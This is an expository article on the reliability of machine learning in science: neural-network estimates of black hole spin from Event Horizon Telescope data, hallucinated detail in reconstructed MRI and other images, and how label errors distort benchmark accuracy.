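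Each simulation follows hot, magnetised gas as it falls towards a black hole, and a second program calculates the radio waves that would reach Earth. The gas simulation gives the temperature of the ions, but the radio waves come from the electrons. Janssen and colleagues set the electron temperature with the formula

T_e = T_i · (1 + β²)/(1 + R·β²),

where T_i is the ion temperature and β is the gas pressure divided by the magnetic pressure. In strongly magnetised regions such as the jet, β is small and the two temperatures are nearly equal. In the disk, β is large and the electrons are about R times cooler than the ions. A high R therefore makes the disk fainter, so more of the light comes from the jet.

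For Sagittarius A*, the library combines two magnetic states, five spins, four values of R, nine viewing angles and seven orientations on the sky. Each of these 2,520 combinations has 100 synthetic observations, so the 252,000 training examples contain only five different spins. M87* has only 60 combinations, because astronomers already know its viewing angle and orientation from its large jet, but it has 600,000 synthetic observations. Less conventional black holes bring the total to 962,000.

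To make the synthetic data realistic, Janssen and colleagues simulated the path of the signal to the telescopes. They included the blurring of Sagittarius A* by gas in the Milky Way, absorption and turbulence in the Earth's atmosphere, telescope pointing errors, receiver noise, and errors of 3% to 8% in each telescope's sensitivity. They then calibrated the synthetic data with the same software as the real data.

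### The estimates

The networks are Bayesian, so many of their parameters are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each pass through the network draws new values from these distributions and gives a slightly different answer. Janssen and colleagues made 1,000 copies of each real observation, varied the known measurement errors in each copy, and ran each copy through the network 1,000 times. They reported the spread of the million answers as the uncertainty.

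| Setting | Values in the library | Estimate for Sagittarius A* | Estimate for M87* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | −0.94, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.94 | 0.8 to 0.9 | −0.94 to −0.5 |
| Temperature ratio R | 1, 10, 40, 160 (also 20 and 80 for M87*) | about 14 | 160 |
| Magnetic field | strong or weak | undecided | strong |
| Viewing angle | 10°, 30°, … 170° | 162° or 29° | fixed in advance |
| Orientation on the sky | 0°, 30°, … 180° | 106° to 137° | fixed in advance |

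Calling a spin of 0.8 to 0.9 "near top speed" overstates how fast the black hole turns. At spin a, the edge of a black hole turns at a/(1 + √(1 − a²)) of the maximum rate for its mass, which is 50% for a spin of 0.8 and 63% for 0.9.

### How the library shaped the answers

No training example for Sagittarius A* had a spin between 0.5 and 0.94, so the estimate of 0.8 to 0.9 is an interpolation across a wide gap. Interpolation can work well, but when the gap was wide, Kang and colleagues' video networks pulled speeds absent from the training data towards those in it. Something similar may have happened with M87*. Its estimates cluster at −0.5 and −0.94, and Janssen and colleagues think this is probably because these are neighbouring values in the library. They argue that the best-fitting spin lies between the two.

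The estimated temperature ratio for M87* was 160, the highest value in the library. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that a higher value might fit better. They also suggest that real electrons may get extra energy from processes missing from the simulations, such as the sudden rearrangement of magnetic fields. The estimate is therefore better understood as a lower limit.

Two networks for Sagittarius A* differed only in training length, 60 passes through the data or 50, yet one gave a viewing angle of 162° and the other 29°. Both results mean that we see the black hole nearly along its axis, but they imply opposite directions for the gas. An angle of 162° is equivalent to 18° with the gas circling the other way, and the remaining 11° difference is smaller than the 20° steps between angles in the simulation library. Janssen and colleagues prefer 162° because other instruments have recorded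 clockwise motion, so their choice of direction rests on evidence from outside the network.

Janssen and colleagues also tried libraries of other types of black hole, including one of electrically charged black holes. A network trained on that library could not reliably estimate any setting, even on simulated data. They attribute the failure on spin to charge and spin having similar effects on the data. The charged simulations also lacked polarisation, but a network trained on uncharged black holes without polarisation could still estimate spin to within about 10%. The published spins therefore assume that the charge is zero. Most astrophysicists would accept this assumption, since a charged black hole would quickly attract the opposite charge from the surrounding gas.

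Another library contained only non-rotating black holes from a theory of gravity that goes beyond Einstein's. A network trained on it gave a temperature ratio of about 16, an orientation of about 135° and a viewing angle of 39° for the real Sagittarius A*, all close to the main results. Janssen and colleagues find this agreement encouraging, and it suggests that these three estimates are not very sensitive to the theory of gravity. But it also means that a network can give sensible-looking answers when every black hole in its library has zero spin. If a rotating and a non-rotating black hole produce nearly the same visibilities, those visibilities can't justify choosing one library over the other.

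### What the validation errors measure

Janssen and colleagues report typical validation errors of about 10% for Sagittarius A* and 0.3% for M87*, calculated on a held-out tenth of the synthetic observations. The held-out data came from the same simulations as the training set, so any physical effect missing from the training set was also missing from the validation set.

Suppose magnetic fields near Sagittarius A* accelerate some electrons to very high energies, and this makes a black hole with a spin of 0.5 look like a simulated one with a spin of 0.85. The network would output 0.85 for the real black hole. Its validation error would be 10% with or without these electrons.

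The simulations do leave out such electrons. They also assume that the gas is pure hydrogen, does not cool by radiating, and starts out in the plane of the black hole's equator. There is direct evidence that something important is missing or wrong. *Signatures of Black Hole Spin in Horizon-Scale Polarimetry* (2026) reports that none of the standard EHT simulations passes every test that the EHT Collaboration applied to Sagittarius A*. Most of them vary more in brightness than the real object does.

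The networks' estimates were more spread out on real data than on simulated data, which also suggests a mismatch between the two. Janssen and colleagues attribute this to missing physics, sparse sampling of the settings, or both. The extra spread is a useful warning, but it does not show whether the true spin is higher or lower than the estimate.

A less realistic library can even lower the validation error. When Janssen and colleagues left out every source of error except receiver noise, validation errors fell sharply, although the training set had only 25,000 examples. They warn that a network trained this way would probably be wrong on real data. Similarly, M87* had a validation error about 30 times smaller than that of Sagittarius A*, but its temperature ratio was at the limit of the library and its spin estimate covers a wider range.

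### A test with a different simulation code

Running a network on output from a different simulation code is a harder test, which cosmologists also use for networks trained on simulated maps of the universe. Janssen and colleagues tried it with four simulated black holes. The other code solves the same basic equations but uses a different set-up and a different method of calculating the light.

| Black hole | True settings | Network's answer |
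|---|---|---|
| M87*, settings in the library | weak field, spin 0, R = 40 | weak field, spin about 0, R = 9 |
| Sagittarius A*, settings in the library | weak field, spin 0.94, R = 1, angle 70° | weak field, spin 0.94, R = 34, angle 106° |
| M87*, spin not in the library | strong field, spin −0.6, R = 160 | several separate answers |
| Sagittarius A*, spin, R and angle not in the library | strong field, spin −0.1, R = 30, angle 40° | weak field, spin −0.91, R = 160, angle 79° |

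The first two results are good for spin and poor for the temperature ratio. (An angle of 106° is equivalent to 74° with the gas circling the other way.) In the third case, the network's answers were split between conflicting values, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong.

There was no such warning in the fourth case. The network predicted a rapid spin for a black hole that hardly rotated, and its error of 0.81 was about 20 times the stated uncertainty. It also predicted a weak magnetic field with certainty. Janssen and colleagues traced the mistake to the visibilities, which were closer to those of a training example with a weak field and a spin of −0.94 than to those of the example with the most similar settings. They attribute the mistake to gaps between the library's settings and recommend a finer grid, although each added simulation takes a lot of computing. This test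 changed the code as well as the settings, so the change of code may also have contributed, and a finer grid would not help with that.

In the fourth case, the network was badly wrong without giving widely spread or conflicting answers. Janssen and colleagues treat such answers as the sign of data that the network cannot handle, and they saw none in their estimates for the real Sagittarius A*, so those estimates could also be badly wrong. Four tests are too few to estimate how often a network fails this way.

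### The objection about data quality

Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on Sagittarius A*, was sympathetic to the project but doubted the result. He argued in Live Science's *'Artificial intelligence is not a miracle cure'* that the relatively low quality of the EHT data could have biased the network in unexpected ways. Janssen agreed that the data are very difficult to work with, and thought a neural network was ideally suited to the problem.

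According to the papers, the networks trained only on synthetic data, and their outputs are settings such as spin. This contradicts the same article's claims that the team trained the network on noisy EHT data that others had discarded, and that the network produced a new image. Poor data could still affect the result if the synthetic noise differs from the real noise, or if the real observation contains too little information.

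Janssen and colleagues checked the first possibility in several ways. They trained each candidate design three times from different random starting points, and kept it only if the three networks agreed to within 10% on every setting, for both real and simulated data. They also repeated the analysis on data with additional calibration, and the estimates did not visibly change. Finally, they tested the effect of magnetised gas, which rotates the polarisation of radio waves on their way to Earth. Removing half or all of the average measured rotation did not change the estimates.

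These checks address concerns about known errors in the data well, but one further check points to a weakness in the physics. When Janssen and colleagues added a rotation that changed over time, the network's estimates also changed. They conclude that the network uses rapid changes in polarisation to estimate the spin and the viewing angle. Those changes arise in the turbulent gas close to the black hole, where the simulations rely on a simplified formula for the electrons. Better telescopes would reduce the noise but would not correct this formula.

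### Other estimates from the same kind of data

A second group trained networks on simulations of M87*, with less success. In *Parameter Inference of Black Hole Images using Deep Learning in Visibility Space*, O, Protopapas and colleagues (2025) used brightness without polarisation and added only receiver noise. They trained one set of networks on simulations with strong magnetic fields and another on simulations with weak ones, then applied both to eight real datasets from four days in April 2017.

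The networks trained on strong fields gave spins from −0.9 to 0.7, depending on the dataset. Those trained on weak fields gave much more consistent estimates, −0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. This is within the range that Janssen and colleagues found, but other evidence favours strong fields in M87*, so the more consistent estimates came from the less plausible simulations. O and colleagues concluded that they could not meaningfully constrain the spin. Consistent results across days show that a network responds to something stable in the data, but that may not be the spin.

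Observing a black hole repeatedly may make its spin easier to estimate. In simulations with strong fields and noise, networks given a single snapshot had an R² of 0.27 for spin, while networks given ten snapshots in sequence reached 0.91. The snapshots were about 35 days apart, so a real observation of this kind would take most of a year.

In *Measuring the Black Hole and Accretion Parameters of Sagittarius A\**, Marazzo-Nowicki, Tiede and colleagues (2026) analysed the EHT data from the same day without a neural network. They modelled the glowing gas as two thin cones around the spin axis and fitted these directly to two-minute segments of data. Like Janssen and colleagues, they found that we see the black hole nearly along its axis, at an angle of about 9°. But the data hardly constrained the spin, and they found an orientation on the sky of about 7°, compared with Janssen and colleagues'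 106° to 137°. The orientation is uncertain by more than 40° because the source changes so quickly. Their model is simpler than the simulations and they did not use polarisation, so the network may have used information that they lacked.

*Ring Position Angles and Spin in M87\* and Sgr A\** (2026) compares simulations with the uneven brightness of the ring in the 2017 data. At a viewing angle of 30°, simulations at every spin sampled are compatible with the observations. *Signatures of Black Hole Spin* describes a polarisation model that favours a low or intermediate spin for Sagittarius A\* over a high one, although this result depends on assumptions about how the gas emits light and rotates its polarisation.

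Other work also supports a high spin, but the estimates rest on considerably different descriptions of the black hole. The EHT Collaboration's best-fitting simulation from 2024 has a spin of 0.94, but its temperature ratio is 160, compared with the network's 14. Daly and colleagues estimated a spin of 0.90 ± 0.06 from X-ray and radio observations. *The Spin Angular Momentum and Black Hole Mass Components of Sagittarius A\** (2026) uses their results to calculate that rotational energy equivalent to about 620,000 solar masses could in principle be extracted from the black hole. The method used by Daly and colleagues assumes that Sagittarius A* produces a narrow outflow, while Janssen and colleagues found little emission from a jet.

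### A measurement that needs no simulated gas

Stars that orbit Sagittarius A* could provide a better test. A rotating black hole drags space around with it, which slowly turns the plane of a nearby star's orbit. The effect depends on the spin and the orbit but not on how the gas emits light. In July 2026, *Discovery of a star sensitive to the spin of Sgr A\** (2026) announced the first star suitable for this measurement. The star, S301, is faint, orbits every 8.7 years and reaches 25,000 km/s.

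In *S301 and friends*, Piran, Amaro-Seoane, Genzel and colleagues (2026) calculate that the plane of S301's orbit would turn by at most 0.00096 radians (about 0.055°) per orbit. This is roughly 30 times as much as for S2, which previously held the record for the closest known approach to the black hole. Other matter near the black hole could also turn the orbit, so they propose using S2 and similar stars to measure that contribution and subtract it.

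Nobody has yet measured the spin this way, and two different orbits still fit the observations of S301. According to a forecast in the discovery paper, observations through 2035 would reduce the uncertainty in the spin to below 0.2 if no other matter disturbs the orbit. Such a measurement would be precise enough to distinguish a spin of 0.85 from one near zero, and it would give astronomers a label for a real black hole without relying on the simulation library.

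## Invented detail in images reconstructed from noisy data

Many different images can fit the data from a medical scanner, just as they can for the Event Horizon Telescope. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which a computer turns into an image, and hospitals often skip many of those frequencies to shorten the scan. A neural network can fill in the missing information with patterns from its training set, but the resulting image may show structures that the scanned object does not have.

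### Measurements that fit more than one image

Recovering an image from indirect measurements is an inverse problem. In the simplest case,

y = Ax + e,

where x is the list of true pixel values, y the measurements, e the noise, and A a matrix that describes how the instrument turns an image into measurements. The problem is ambiguous if two different images give the same y, or values of y that differ by less than the noise.

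Suppose an image has two pixels, with a true brightness of 2 on the left and 8 on the right, and a noiseless instrument measures only their sum. The measurement is 10, which also fits (5, 5), (10, 0) and infinitely many other pairs. A network reconstructing the image still outputs one pair, and which one depends on its training set.

| Training images | Output for a sum of 10 |
|---|---|
| Both pixels equally bright | (5, 5) |
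| Left pixel four times as bright as the right | (8, 2) |
| Only the left pixel bright | (10, 0) |

All three outputs add up to 10, so checking them against the measurement reveals no error. More training images of the same kind would not help either.

If half the training images are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), a network's output depends on its loss. As in weather forecasting, a network that minimises squared error outputs the average, (5, 5), which resembles no training image. A generative model, which learns to produce realistic images, outputs (10, 0) or (0, 10) at random. Its outputs look right, but their squared error, summed over both pixels, averages 100, compared with 50 for (5, 5).

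Researchers call invented structures hallucinations. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines them as content that the reconstruction method introduces or greatly amplifies, that looks meaningful, and that the measurement does not justify. Blur and missing texture do not necessarily count, but an erased structure can if convincing normal tissue appears in its place. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues also treat such cases as hallucinations.

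### Why accuracy and stability conflict

In *The Troublesome Kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to the kernel of A, the set of images that A turns into zero. In the two-pixel example, the kernel consists of (1, −1) and its multiples, because adding 3 to one pixel and subtracting 3 from the other leaves the sum unchanged.

They prove that a method that is too accurate on one image can wrongly transfer its details to another. For example, if only the sum of two pixels is measured, a network that reconstructs (10, 0) correctly must output (10, 0) whenever the sum is 10. It therefore gives the same output when the object is (0, 10), showing a bright left pixel that does not exist.

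Measurements that contain only faint evidence cause a related problem. Suppose the instrument also measures one hundredth of the difference between the left and right pixels. This second measurement is 0.1 for (10, 0) and −0.1 for (0, 10), so without noise it identifies the image. A network could multiply it by 100 to recover the difference, but noise of 0.3 would then change the estimated difference by 30 and each pixel by 15, which is more than the total brightness of the object. A network that does not use the second measurement is stable, but it gets at least one of the two images wrong.

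The same reasoning applies to any pair of images. If they are a distance D apart and a network reconstructs both with an error of at most ε, its two outputs must differ by at least D − 2ε. This creates an accuracy–stability trade-off, because a network that accurately reconstructs both images from only slightly different measurements must be very sensitive to small changes in its input, including noise.

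The theorems cover every reconstruction method, including those without a network. Gottschling and colleagues also show that hallucinations and instabilities are not rare in the settings where they occur, and that standard training may encourage them. One likely reason is that the loss rewards accuracy on every training image, even when the measurement contains too little information to justify it.

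Iagaru and colleagues put a lower limit on the error. More than one realistic image can fit the same measurement to within the noise. If the two most different ones are a distance D apart, any single answer must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. In the example where only the sum is measured, these two images are (10, 0) and (0, 10), because brightness cannot be negative. They are 14.1 apart, so every answer is wrong by at least 7.1 for one of them. Adding noise to the training data can make a network more stable, but it does not lower this limit.

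### Withheld digits and inserted structures

Experiments showed both kinds of failure before the theory explained them. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT. They added playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images, simulated the measurements, and checked whether the additions survived reconstruction. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased them all. DAGAN, trained on brain scans, blurred them badly. Deep MRI, trained on heart scans, preserved them well, although its training set contained no letters or symbols.

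Deep MRI was much less reliable in another test, in which Antun and colleagues searched for the tiny change to an image that would most alter each network's output. A change too small to see distorted Deep MRI's reconstruction. Networks that were very stable in one of the two tests tended to be very unstable in the other. Three networks produced worse images when given more measurements than they had been trained to use.

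The tiny changes did not affect established methods that use no training images, so the measurements contained enough information for a stable reconstruction, unlike the sum of two pixels. However, the search targeted the networks, not the older methods, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the networks. A search for the worst case also does not show how often ordinary noise would do similar damage.

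A network can reconstruct kinds of object missing from its training set if the measurement determines the image. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen small, blurred images of handwritten digits, after removing every 1, 3 and 4 from the training set. They trained one network without noise and two with different amounts of it, then inspected the reconstructions of 100 test images. The network trained without noise made almost perfect reconstructions, even of 1s, 3s and 4s. The other two sometimes invented strokes, and the one trained with more noise did so more often.

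The difference arose because some of the blurred images were very similar. No two digits in the collection had exactly the same blurred version, so without noise each blurred image matched only one digit. But the most similar ones were only 0.2 to 0.4 units apart, so at noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6 some pairs of digits fitted the same measurement.

In one case, the network trained with the most noise turned a 4 into a 9. Iagaru and colleagues blurred this 9 again, made 50 copies with different noise, and ran the network on each. Every output was closer to the 9 than to the original 4. Consistent outputs from noisy copies are therefore not evidence that a structure is real. The experiment varied the noise but not the training set, so it does not show how many of these errors a network trained on all ten digits would have made.

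The same team tested an MRI network on brain scans with about an eighth of the usual measurements. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part that the measurements could not detect, and pasted it into another. A cyst in the pineal gland and several blood vessels still looked realistic after this treatment. None of these appeared in the network's reconstructions, which were nearly the same as those made without the additions, so a patient with that cyst would appear to have a normal brain.

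The researchers selected details that barely changed the measurement, so any method that relied on the data would have had trouble recovering them. The test shows that a medically relevant structure can be this hard to detect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The cyst came from the same collection of scans as the training images, so even familiar structures can disappear. Clinical scanners combine several receiver coils, which provide more information than the single coil simulated here.

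Larger structures are often more reliable. When the team tried to paste in a tumour-like mass, much of it affected the data, so the part that the measurements could not register looked quite different from the original mass. They found a similar contrast in satellite images sharpened from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. The coarse image could not show whether some buildings were in good condition, but it contained evidence of a group of houses. One reconstruction can thus include both well-supported structures and guesses, and they may look equally sharp.

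Iagaru and colleagues cite an evaluation on hospital scans of Deep Resolve Boost, commercial software that uses neural networks to reconstruct images from faster MRI scans. Image quality was as good as or better than in standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, false bright areas in the temporal lobes looked like possible disease, but other scans confirmed there were no lesions. The faster scans also collected less data, so the network may not have caused every artefact.

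### Mars images with up to 99% of the area masked

Some successes at filling in missing data come from tests on images very similar to the training set. Scharf (2025), in *The model is the message*, trained autoencoders to restore photographs of Mars with 50% to 99% of their pixels blanked out at random. An autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. With 90% of the pixels missing, the restored images looked much like those restored with 50% missing. With 99% missing, the largest features were recognisable.

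The training images were 5,000 overlapping squares from a single photograph taken by the Perseverance rover. The test squares came from a separate strip of the same photograph, so the stretch of ground, the light and the camera were all the same. Scharf also used squares from this strip to decide how long to train, so the test was not fully independent. The results are good evidence that a small network can fill gaps in familiar terrain, but little evidence of how it would perform elsewhere on Mars. Scharf presents the work as a proof of principle, not as a general model of the Martian surface.

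The masking also limits what any network could recover. Each square has 128 × 128 pixels, so 1,638 remain when 90% are blank and 164 when 99% are. A pebble that covers 3 × 3 pixels has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of losing all its pixels at 90% masking and a 91% chance at 99%. A network may still draw a pebble there, but only as a guess based on the stony ground around it.

Scharf also gave the networks a photograph of a sunflower. A network trained without masking reproduced most of the shapes but gave them the colours of the Martian ground. This input was complete, so the wrong colours must have come from what the network had learned. When 98% of the pixels were blank, the shapes were badly distorted too.

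A distant spacecraft could save a lot of transmission time by sending a tenth of an image's pixels and having the rest restored on Earth. This is riskier in a search for signs of life, because the most valuable feature might look like nothing in the training set.

### What average pixel errors miss

The average error in the Mars images was about 3% of the brightness range with half the pixels blank, and about 5% with 99% blank. Scharf explains that it rose so little because the network outputs values close to the average of its training images when the input contains almost no information, and most pixels on evenly coloured ground are close to that average anyway. The variance of the errors grew much more, by a factor of about 3.5.

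Averages also hide small mistakes in otherwise accurate images. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error of pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher PSNR is better. Take a brain image of 320 × 320 pixels. Suppose one reconstruction is perfect except that it omits a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels, each of which is wrong by 0.5. Its MSE is 100 × 0.25/102,400, or 0.00024, and its PSNR is 36.1. A second reconstruction shows the lesion but makes every pixel wrong by 0.02, which few people would notice. Its PSNR is 34.0, so the image without the lesion gets the better score.

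*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in network outputs. In its examples from industrial inspection and brain tumour scans, images with invented structures scored better than slightly blurred but correct ones on PSNR and on two measures designed to match human judgements of similarity.

They then built a generator to add false structures to reconstructed brain scans. In one version these structures contradict the measurement, and in the other they agree with it. The table gives the mean squared error in the affected areas.

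| Reconstruction | Mismatch with the measurement | Error in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False structures that contradict the measurement | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False structures that agree with the measurement | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The false structures in the last row fitted the measurement better than the ordinary reconstruction did, although the error in the image was nearly twice as large. A check against the measurement can catch the structures in the second row but not those in the third. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The generator was built to produce such errors, so these results do not show how often networks make them without it.

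Marking the errors by hand is an unreliable alternative. When two experts marked invented areas in 50 images, their agreement score was only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Better scores focus on small areas of the image. Iagaru and colleagues measure the error only in the region around a detail, so the rest of the image doesn't dilute it. Kim and colleagues compare images patch by patch and give some patches more weight than others, which made their score considerably better at detecting invented structures. Both approaches compare against the correct image, so researchers can use them to test a method in advance but not to check a reconstruction of an object that nobody has imaged in full.

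### Learned and hand-written assumptions

Networks, like any other method, must make some assumption to choose one image for an ambiguous measurement. Hand-written rules can be just as wrong. The maximum entropy method selects the most even image the data allow, so for two pixels that sum to 10 it gives (5, 5). A rule that selects the image with the fewest bright pixels gives a tie between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the object is (2, 8), all these answers are wrong. The lower limit that Iagaru and colleagues derived applies equally to hand-written rules and to the newest generative models.

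A learned assumption can be much more informative. If the left pixel is always twice as bright as the right one in real objects, a sum of 10 has only one realistic solution, about (6.7, 3.3). Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a brain looks like, but a network can learn many of its regularities from scans. It can then produce useful images from fewer measurements, as long as the new brain shares those regularities. The simulation library that Janssen and colleagues used for black holes serves a similar purpose.

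The main advantage of hand-written rules is that users can see their assumptions. A method that favours smooth images will tend to blur a small lesion, and a radiologist who knows this can allow for it. A network's assumptions are spread over its training set and parameters, and when they are wrong, the result may look like normal anatomy. Some hand-written methods also come with proofs of stability. However, they have drawbacks too. Scharf notes that maximum entropy, for example, can take a lot of computing and depends on assumptions about how pixel values and noise are distributed.

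When several realistic images still fit the data, only a different measurement can show which is correct. In the example, measuring the left pixel by itself would determine both pixels, whatever the training set contained. In MRI, this means recording more of the skipped frequencies, which takes up some of the time the network was meant to save.

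## Audits of labels and incomplete ground truth

Tests of classifiers depend on correct labels, just as tests of reconstructed images depend on correct reference images. Simulated images come with exact labels, but people who label real images make mistakes and overlook objects. A model's score on real images therefore measures its agreement with the labels, which may be higher or lower than its agreement with the ground truth. Researchers estimate the difference by auditing the labels, either checking them again or comparing them with better evidence.

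### How wrong labels distort accuracy

Suppose a test has two classes, such as tumour and normal tissue. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, the model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The better model still has the higher expected score, but the gap between the two has shrunk by a tenth. (With many classes, the second term almost disappears, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label.)

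Often the errors are not independent, because a network can learn its annotators' mistakes. If they always label a certain kind of inflamed tissue as tumour, a network that does the same can score 100% with a true accuracy of 95%. It then beats the perfect model by 5 percentage points, although it is really 5 points worse. More generally, if a model repeats a fraction q of the wrong labels,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + e(2q − 1).

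Suppose 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, and one model repeats 60% of those mistakes while another repeats 40%. If both models classify the rest of the mislabelled images correctly, the first gets an undeserved advantage of 2 points. A lead of a point or two on such a test therefore can't be trusted until someone has checked the labels, and in the worst case even a lead of 10 points could be undeserved. Only the images on which the two models disagree need checking, because the others can't affect the comparison.

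Label errors can make a chest X-ray model look worse than it is if the model's own errors are independent of them, and better if the model has learned to copy them. This explains two findings that seem to conflict, both about datasets in which many labels come from programs that read radiologists' written reports. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found in simulations that errors in such labels make accurate models look worse than they are. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models can look better than they are, because they learn to reproduce a dataset's mistakes. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a score well above 1 − e is a sign of copying, because a model can only reach it by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

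### Errors in standard test sets

The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, an algorithm used a network's predictions to flag labels that looked implausible. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or each of a random sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

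On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches, and was 5.8% for the 50,000 ImageNet images usually used for testing. These are minimum figures because the workers saw only examples that the algorithm had picked out as suspicious. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that it had not picked out, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. In more than half of those cases, the label was correct but the image also showed an object from another class.

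Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 networks on the whole ImageNet test. But on the mislabelled images that had a clear correct answer, the network that best matched the original labels fell from first place to 29th, while a much smaller network, ResNet-18, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from the method, because a closely related network, ResNet-50, had picked out the suspicious images and suggested the new labels, which favours networks that give similar answers.

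In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet test images. Accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for networks trained on labelled images, but by 5 to 6 points for language models that accept images. The old labels had therefore put the language models at a disadvantage of about 4 points or more, probably because the other networks had learned ImageNet's labelling habits from its training set. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can label a collection of this size properly in one pass, because some errors and unclear class definitions become apparent only during the work.

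Test sets made from difficult images contain even more errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. Of 5,464 images that could be compared with newer annotations, 32% had no correct label. This can happen even when few of the original labels are wrong. If 5% are wrong, and a model disagrees with 10% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones, then label errors account for 0.045/(0.095 + 0.045), or 32%, of its apparent failures. Researchers who collect a model's failures to study unfamiliar phenomena will also collect many labelling mistakes.

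### Audits of scientific images

Labelling scientific images takes more expertise than labelling everyday objects, but audits find similar problems. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. The network's output differed from the labels on 44 images. Of these, 11 were labelled parasite-free but classified as containing parasites, and 33 were the reverse. Three epidemiologists rescored the 44 images without seeing the labels, mixed with 40 images on which the network's output matched the label.

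| Label | Network | Images checked | Panel rejected the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parasite | Parasite | 11 | 6 |
| Parasite | No parasite | 33 | 3 |
| Parasite | Parasite | 20 | 0 |
| No parasite | No parasite | 20 | 5 |

The first row suggests that over half of the network's apparent false alarms were real parasites that the original annotators had missed. But in the last row, the panel also saw parasites in a quarter of the images that both the network and the annotators had called clean. An audit of disagreements alone would have missed these errors. The samples are too small to show that the network was good at finding missed parasites, since the difference between 6 in 11 and 5 in 20 could be due to chance.

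Another audit used a random sample. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 training images of eight tissue types. Their judgements agreed with the original labels with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement c that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).

If the eight types were equally common, c would be 1/8 and a kappa of 0.82 would mean 84% agreement, so agreement that researchers call good can leave about one label in six in dispute.

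The source of the labels can matter as much as their quality. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels for the same 650 X-rays. Two people who looked at the images found fluid around the lungs in 122 and 114 cases, and the final labels, after their disagreements were settled, had 136. Two others, who read only the written reports, found it in 92 and 93. A model that matched the final image labels exactly would therefore have a precision of at most 68% when scored against the report labels.

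Error rates from different audits are hard to compare because each defines an error differently. For skin images, *CleanPatrick* (2025) counts only labels that medical crowd workers judged clearly wrong and excludes all doubtful cases.

### Disagreement between experts

Specialists disagree about how to label some images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, all five said yes for 32 images and no for 200. They disagreed on the other 268. A majority vote gives each of these a definite label, so a mistake on a three-to-two case counts against a model as much as a mistake on a unanimous one.

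Pathologists have the same difficulty. In *AI Algorithm for Lung Adenocarcinoma Pattern Quantification (PATQUANT)*, 13 lung specialists from five countries and one model identified the main growth pattern in 283 tumour regions. The model's average agreement with the specialists was higher than that of 8 of the 13. This is good evidence that the model performs within the range of specialists, but not that it is right more often than those eight, because there was no independent answer to check against. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* used three pathologists per image and still found more disagreement than expected on some rare patterns. Three opinions are too few to estimate how much specialists in general would disagree on such patterns.

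Experts also sometimes label the same image differently when they see it again. In *The impact of human expert visual inspection*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) studied how people recognise gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a massive galaxy bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs, a ring or several images. The 55 participants, mostly researchers in the field, graded 1,489 images on a four-step scale from certain lens to very unlikely. They gave repeated images the same grade 73% of the time. They differed greatly in how many lenses they found, but neither experience nor confidence predicted who would do well.

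### Real objects missing from a catalogue

When a model is used to find objects, the most common fault in the ground truth is that some objects are missing. Suppose a region contains 1,000 real craters and a catalogue lists 700 of them. A model reports 900 craters, of which 800 are real and 650 are in the catalogue.

| | Measured against the catalogue | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of reports that are right) | 650/900 = 72% | 800/900 = 89% |
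| Recall (share of craters found) | 650/700 = 93% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

Precision measured against the catalogue is too low because 150 of the 250 supposed false alarms are real craters. The catalogue also makes recall look higher than it is, since the model found 93% of the catalogued craters but only half of the 300 uncatalogued ones. Recall is likely to be overestimated in this way whenever people and models overlook the same difficult objects.

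In *Lunar Crater Identification via Deep Learning* (2018), 42% of the craters that a network found were missing from the catalogue, and most of those that people checked appeared to be genuine. Each crater missing from the catalogue counted as an error and lowered the F1 score, so tuning favoured settings that found fewer new craters.

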